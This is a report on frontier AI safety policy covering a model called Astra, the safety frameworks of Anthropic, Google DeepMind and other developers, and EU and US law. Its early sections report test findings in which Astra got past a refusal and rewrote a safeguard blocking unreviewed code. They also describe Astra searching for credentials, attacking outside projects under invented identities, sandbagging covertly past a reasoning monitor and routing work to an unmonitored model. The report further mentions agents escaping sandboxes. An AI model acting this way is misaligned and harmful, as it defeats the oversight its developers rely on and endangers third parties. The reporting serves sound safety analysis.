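The reviewer test begins just after a refusal in a staged office task, so it covers only one kind of obstacle. The stakes in the test of warnings are mostly low, and other controls would have stopped many of the attempts. Even so, Astra pushed past the barrier in nearly one in five runs.

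OpenAI modelled the hacking test on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents attacked outside systems to find answers. Astra's score of zero is encouraging because OpenAI says it did not train the model on imitations of this test. But the test contains only two systems that a model might wrongly attack, and OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show how Astra would treat every boundary in real use.

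The last row comes from replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from inside OpenAI, with another AI model imitating the responses of the company's software. Astra received 34 serious flags, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one of Astra's cases, a safeguard blocked it from releasing unreviewed code, so it rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception. Astra also searched for login credentials more often than its predecessor. These rates are based on work by OpenAI's own engineers, and customers may use the model quite differently.

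### Restricted access and monitoring

OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them later to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders use demonstration exploits to check how serious a flaw is. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write one with the standard safeguards, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue.

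Access rules therefore remove almost all of this ability for someone who asks openly, but the figures do not measure what happens when a user disguises the request. They also show how much the access rules depend on vetting, since a stolen Daybreak Blue account would be far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. Individual members must turn on extra account security.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will block some of defenders' legitimate work on fixing weaknesses. Delaying that work is harmful if attackers can use other models.

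OpenAI also extended a version of its internal monitoring to customers. The system reads Astra's reasoning and actions as it works with tools, and can pause or end a conversation if it detects serious unauthorised behaviour. It runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each step beforehand, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the system intervenes. Some requests through the programming interface carry nothing that links them into one conversation, and the system can't pause those automatically.

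### Evidence that the safeguards may be weaker than they look

The most serious contrary evidence concerns monitoring, and much of it comes from OpenAI. Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. When OpenAI told models to follow a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems before.

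A model with these abilities could hide its intentions. OpenAI tested this by instructing models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

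This affects the ratings as well as the safeguards. OpenAI's findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement depend on the model having done its best in tests. Nothing suggests that it held back, but its written reasoning is no longer much evidence that it didn't.

Other results limit the concern. Astra hid its underperformance only when instructed to. A monitor that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack in one hacking test and nearly all sabotage attempts in another test. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The remaining weakness is in detecting harmful actions that resemble honest mistakes. In one example, Astra sent work to an unmonitored model while presenting the change as a routine test, and a monitor with full access did not flag it.

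Outside testers found that Astra could still overstep. AISI gave it difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where the internet appeared to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some of these runs, it invented identities and made honest contributions to win the developers' trust before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 of 500 runs.

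This is close to the behaviour that Astra never showed in OpenAI's own hacking test, which shows how much a score of zero can depend on the scenario. AISI noted that Astra often suspected, sometimes correctly, that it was in a simulation, and that it was unclear whether this suspicion affected its behaviour. The finding is much less worrying if Astra attacks only targets it knows to be fake, but models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

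Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a large improvement in Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in up to half of its runs across Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation. Apollo, which had three days for its work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

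OpenAI argues that releasing Astra is justified despite the weaker monitoring because the model is better aligned, and so less likely to do anything a monitor needs to catch. Most of the test results support this. But the two safeguards are linked, because a model that recognises tests and controls its written reasoning makes both the evidence of alignment less reliable and monitoring less effective. When OpenAI left out the coding tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is some reassurance, though leaving out those tasks can't account for suspicion that a model never writes down.

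### What "sufficiently minimize" means

OpenAI released Astra because its leadership judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, argues that this phrase sets no standard, because any safeguard that reduced the risk enough would be adequate for any dangerous ability. On its account, a standard depends on how much reduction is enough and how sure the company has to be. The critique also objects that staff may choose which claims to rely on, and that good behaviour in tests cannot rule out a model that misbehaves only rarely and outside the tests. More than a year before Astra, it pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models.

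OpenAI's documents contain a partial answer. The framework requires staff to choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. OpenAI presents its lists of safeguards as examples because the right ones depend on the model and how the company releases it. A fixed list written in 2025 would have missed some of the safeguards OpenAI added for Astra after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it publishes only a summary of the Safeguards Report because the full report contains details that could help attackers.

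OpenAI has standards for its safeguards, but outsiders can't see what they are. The Astra system card reports many results but few of the levels that the safeguards had to reach. For example, it reports that the model refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, but not whether 85% would have delayed the release. OpenAI could publish such minimums without revealing how to defeat a safeguard.

OpenAI's position on monitoring has the same gap. The company says it will not accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it doesn't specify the limit. Until it does, it can see the next model's results before deciding whether they are good enough, which is the kind of decision that thresholds were supposed to prevent.

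### The promised revision and safety cases for training

On 18 August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training and release together, but it was still using the 2025 definition of Critical when it released Astra two weeks later. In May OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements but describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

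OpenAI had not published its revised Preparedness Framework by 28 September, when it released guidelines on safety cases for training and said it was still writing a framework to codify them. It published more detail on its containment practices in October and on its safeguards from research to release in November, but neither publication is a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

The 2025 text requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, but its formal reports and recommendations concern deployments. The September guidelines fill this gap by calling for documentation before training continues. They also cover technical safeguards, how staff operate them, and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

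Including past incidents in a written argument for continuing could matter a good deal. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let testing continue after each of several warnings. Someone who had to write such an argument might have considered those warnings together.

For now the guidelines are more an ambition than a rule. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an example, in which OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the barriers around its training systems. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between supposedly isolated tasks. A safety case written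 before that exercise would probably have counted those barriers as evidence that training could safely continue.

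## The frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others

OpenAI promised to halt development in one circumstance and then had to decide for itself what counted as halting. Anthropic, which published the first safety framework, no longer makes a general promise to halt. It relies on public plans, regular reports on its own risks and some outside review. Google DeepMind requires safeguards before releasing a dangerous model but mostly lets the model's development continue.

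### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. For each one, it separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company thinks every leading developer should do. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

| Threshold | Ability that crosses it | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
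|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, the level first used for Claude Opus 4 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Replaces a specialist of a kind that only a few hundred people in the world could match | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
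| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how staff monitor them | Make a strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or AI progress doubles in pace | Log and analyse all critical development work, research stronger security, and test alignment and safeguards | Reach security near level 4, with controls that even the chief executive can't get around |

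The last two columns can differ considerably. If a model crossed the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic could protect its weights less strongly than it thinks the risk requires and still comply with its policy, but it would have to discuss the gap in a public report. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework listed the controls that each level required. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, so it now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and would prefer outside bodies to judge these arguments.

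The automated research threshold has been the hardest to define, and Anthropic revised it in April and again in July. Anthropic considers it crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI to improve at twice the earlier rate, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress.

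Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the rate, a single year brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Under the July revision, a steady overall pace of progress does not meet this part of the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic aims to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. As a side effect, the company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without crossing this part of the threshold, provided the overall pace stayed the same.

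### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It grades them publicly and can change them, although it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal early. The goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method by January 2027 that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and itself judged the goal complete on 6 October.

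Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all released models and some internal ones, including any the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Staff must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, say whether the models have crossed a threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably stop harm from misalignment the company knows about. The section then lists ways the argument could fail and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

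According to a post on a personal blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. It also raised its rating for misalignment, though neither rating went above "low". The gap is the kind of dormant fault that Reason described, in which a layer can fail for months before anybody notices.

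Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, approve each report and any decisions that depend on it. They then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewer may have no financial interest in Anthropic, receives a nearly complete copy and publishes its findings. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it did not do so for the August report. (Zvi Mowshowitz writes detailed commentaries on AI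 companies' safety documents.)

Anthropic has invited some review without being obliged to. In its first Risk Report, in February, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR (2026) said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Outside reviewers can therefore publish an unfavourable verdict, but the policy does not require their agreement for a release.

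### The policy applied to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and hacking. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the preceding model had already crossed the first biological threshold, so the main biological question was whether the new model had reached CB-2. Anthropic had specialists work with the new model on two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the specialists' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for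 Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other).

None of the plans scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often cited papers of little relevance or mistook minor variations for new ideas. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what result would have led to the opposite decision. Without an answer, outsiders can see that the numbers are rising but can't tell how close they are to the threshold.

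Anthropic wrote in its system card of 9 November that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, the company said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about a trend.

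The evidence was close to the line. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which put progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. This left room for several readings:

- In its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.
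- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that the private version of Anthropic's figures implied a rate of 1.97 times the baseline, and that most of the researchers involved leaned towards "not crossed".
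- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public assessment that the company had crossed it. She had not worked on the assessment.

It makes sense to allow decisions based on expectations, because measured results arrive late. Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But forecasts are harder to check than results. Zinner notes that Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, and did not say in the filing which models it meant or when it expected them.

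Crossing the threshold puts Anthropic's own plans into effect, but not the stricter industry recommendations. It is less clear whether outside review is required, because that duty applies to a report covering a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its decision on models it had not yet built. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

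Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google works out the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

| Area | Critical level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
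| Hacking | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
| Faster AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automated AI research | Can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

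The numbers follow RAND's security levels. Google's "2+" adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google accepts that states might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but argues that defenders could adapt and that stronger security would sacrifice too much innovation.

In April Google added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers weapons. The other applies when a model is good enough at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the risks, including those from high-risk uses of the model inside the company.

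Before first releasing a new model outside the company, Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each level. For critical levels, it also sets a slightly lower alert threshold to allow for progress before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the critical level and Google prepares a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level, Google may change the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test has become too easy, but it also allows Google to respond to a warning by changing the threshold that triggered it.

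Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 under the previous version of its framework. It reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. The model solved nearly all of the hard challenges in an older test but none of those in a newer set from start to finish. Under the current version, reaching the alert threshold would call for a response plan, and reaching the critical level would also call for a safety case.

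Google accepts the risk from a model if the model has reached none of the levels. If the model has reached one, Google must judge that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. For misuse, this requirement applies only to external releases. For automated research and misalignment, it also applies to high-risk internal use. The requirement does not stop further training in either case, although Google must separately judge that the weights are secure enough for development to continue.

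Google DeepMind's framework lets Google accept less than the recommended security if it matches what other companies provide for similar models, or if Google decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The framework assigns decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming anyone, so an outsider cannot tell who could refuse a release.

### Other developers

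Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, and xAI published a revised one that August. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a framework for developers in general. The table compares these 2025 frameworks and leaves out later revisions, including the second version of the Chinese framework, published in July 2026.

| Developer or institute | Risks covered | Trigger | Required response | Power to halt | Outside review |
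|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | Significant help towards a catastrophic scenario ("high"), or being what makes one possible ("critical") | Reduce the risk to "moderate" before release | Stops development at "critical" if it can't reduce the risk | Experts may help with threat models and tests |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions, or is dishonest in at least half of a test | Improve refusals, filters and training | May shut down a system in an emergency | None required |
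| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, autonomy | "High" or "critical" rating in a detailed assessment | Reduce the rating to "medium" or "low" before release | Pauses development and release if it can't reduce the risk | Experts may help with assessments |
| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research | A critical capability threshold | Add adequate safeguards before release | Withholds the model from release | Experts may help with tests |
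| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | A "yellow line" as a warning, a "red line" as the limit | Strengthen safeguards and restrict use after a yellow line | Recommends suspending development or release after a red line | Recommended |

xAI's limits differ from the others because they measure how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. A highly dangerous model would pass if it refused nearly every restricted question. That says something about the public product, but little about what a thief could do after stripping the refusals from stolen weights.

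### From a promise to pause to a conditional policy

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

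Anthropic had already loosened parts of its framework. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help would lead to more testing, but would no longer automatically require stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people an unguarded model. That may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it came into use.

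Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework went much further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research.

Anthropic gave three reasons for changing its policy besides the ambiguity of its thresholds. Governments had moved slowly and were putting competitiveness first. Some safeguards at the higher levels, such as RAND's security level 5, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Finally, the old policy limited the risk from Anthropic's models regardless of what other developers did. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, the least careful would set the field's pace, and a developer that had stopped could no longer do useful safety research or bring the public the benefits of its models. Anthropic could have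 kept the old structure by writing easy requirements for the higher levels, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

Whether a pause would backfire depends on how much it changes what the others do. Suppose four companies each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe in a year. (These numbers are invented.) The total risk is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.039, or 3.9%

If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the total risk falls to about 3.0%. The pause raises the total above its original level only if it pushes the risk from each of the others above about 1.33%, an increase of a third. If the company that stops was twice as safe as the rest, an increase of about a sixth is enough. A careful company's pause could therefore do harm, but only if its presence was substantially restraining the others. Anthropic did not estimate this effect, and it acknowledges in its policy that the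 situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

Critics objected to the broken promise as well as the reasoning. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly presented the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Another critique, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks whether Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on promises it later abandoned.

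Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and supported the change, replied in his own *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. It had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the policy was binding.

Anthropic has kept a duty to delay in some circumstances. It applies to "highly capable" models, those past the automated research threshold.

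- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
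- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay.

This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, where commercial pressure to continue is strongest. The duties also apply only with clear or strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information. The policy says the company may still pause in other cases and would strongly consider it. But under the old wording, if Anthropic had continued without adequate safeguards, it would have had to break or publicly rewrite a promise. In such a race it can now continue without doing either, so Karnofsky's point that the old promise could be revised does not fully answer the critics.

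### What rivals' behaviour can change

All three leading developers allow competitors' conduct to affect their own safeguards.

| Company | What a rival's conduct can change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may relax a safeguard after a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without one | It must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that severe risk will not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival |
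| Google DeepMind | It may count other public models' weak safeguards when it judges the risk that its own release adds, and may accept lower security | It must judge the remaining risk acceptable, but need not announce the adjustment |
| Anthropic | It has a duty to delay only when it leads or when all its relevant competitors are careful, and may argue that it adds little to existing risk | It must publish the comparison if industry-wide risk is high, and get approval from the board and the Trust if the argument plays a major role |

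Google's reasoning is sound for a single release, because withholding a dangerous ability from its customers may achieve little if that ability is already available elsewhere with few safeguards. Google also argues that some protections, such as strong security for model weights, help society only if the whole field adopts them. But if several companies reason this way, each release shifts the baseline for judging the risk added by the next, as happens with open-weight releases.

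OpenAI's conditions are a better check because people outside the company can see when it uses the exception. However, OpenAI has to stay more protective than only the rival, so its safeguards could be just slightly better than those of the least careful company. Anthropic's rule requires more people inside the company to agree, and its Trust has less reason than an executive to put sales first. None of the three gives an outsider a veto.

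### Outside ratings and disputes about compliance

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on risk, say what ability would make them pause development, or search systematically for unknown dangers. The study graded what companies had written, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework. Several of the frameworks have since changed.

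The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on broader evidence, including their conduct. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. These grades depend on how the panel weighs different kinds of evidence, and are more useful for comparing companies than for judging whether any is safe.

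METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of risks from misaligned agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had redacted information important to the report's conclusions. By November, Anthropic was redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about automated research, so readers may be unable to check an assessment even when a company is willing to take part.

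Disputes about compliance have often depended on how unclear wording was read. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required for models rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could.

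In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing detailed safety information only weeks after the release. Google said that it was meeting its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. Both complaints concerned public documents, and outsiders would find it much harder to detect a breach in how a company tests or uses a model internally.

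Anthropic has admitted some breaches of its policy. In October 2024, it disclosed late tests and weak elicitation. It also said that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy, which was ambiguous about whether an update was required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had significantly affected safety. The current policy calls for an outside check about once a year of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right.

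A broader criticism of the risks Anthropic is taking came on 18 November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. More than 1,000 people have now signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, so Anthropic's owners have a great deal to lose from a long pause.

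### Staff doubts and a voluntary delay

Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models far more capable than their public ones, and had found these internal models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

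Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed a model's public release by six weeks because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have access similar to that of employees. The company also plans to try waiting two weeks before it uses a leading model to help train later ones.

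The delay is evidence that a company can restrain itself at some cost without a binding promise. But it is short, and Anthropic sets its terms. Amodei said that it could last longer if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but CyberScoop reports no standard for judging that progress. Amodei favours compulsory pauses, and suggested that new legislation could let a federal body decide when one is warranted. Companies would then not have to pause alone, at least within the United States, and the decision would no longer belong to the people who profit from a release.

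## What the law requires

Every pause described so far was a company's own decision. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order developers to restrict or withdraw models. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. These laws draw heavily on company practice. They require developers to set capability thresholds and attach safeguards to them, but mostly let developers choose the thresholds and how much risk to accept.

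| Instrument | Who it covers | Main duty | Regulator's powers | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Demand information, test models, order changes, restrict or recall a model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
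| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | State emergency office receives reports, attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers above the same two limits | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers, attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
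| White House accord | Companies that sign | Set up safety teams and hire outside auditors | None in law | None in law | Auditors due by 31 December |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Anyone who develops or uses AI | Recommended safeguards | None of its own | None of its own | Version 2.0, published in September 2025 |

### The EU's compute threshold

Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For a model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that gives

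6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This is just over the EU threshold but only about an eighth of California's.

The Act requires providers of such models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but says little about how. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers severe risks.

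The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. They suggested raising that threshold, letting companies quickly contest the presumption, or adding thresholds based on capability.

### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

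A company that signs the chapter must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

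The company then compares the results with **risk tiers**, the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. In its safety framework, the company describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, which should give it time to prepare.

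AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that setting tiers in advance keeps companies from using their discretion around the time of release, but this is true only while the tiers stay the same. A company can revise its framework, although it must record why and, within five business days, give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A company could therefore move a tier just before a launch, but the regulator would know about it.

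Signatories must then add a **safety margin** to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. In the earlier example of a model that becomes dangerous at a score of 80, a signatory would have to act at some score below 80 and justify how far below.

The company may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If it doesn't, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary. Although the company writes its own definition of "acceptable", this requirement is stricter on paper than Google DeepMind's framework, which mostly lets development continue.

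The chapter is less specific about safeguards. They must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. The chapter lists examples, including filtered training data, refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and access for vetted users. It does not specify how many to combine or require evidence that they fail independently. The EU has therefore adopted capability thresholds explicitly, but has adopted defence in depth mostly by listing examples of safeguards.

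The Code is more detailed about security against theft. Signatories must plan for insiders, including AI models that try to copy their own weights, and for outside criminals, described as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a **Model Report** by the time it releases the model, or an interim version if the office allows a short delay. Like a safety case, the report must justify the decision to proceed and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. For its most capable models, the company must usually update the report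 at least every six months.

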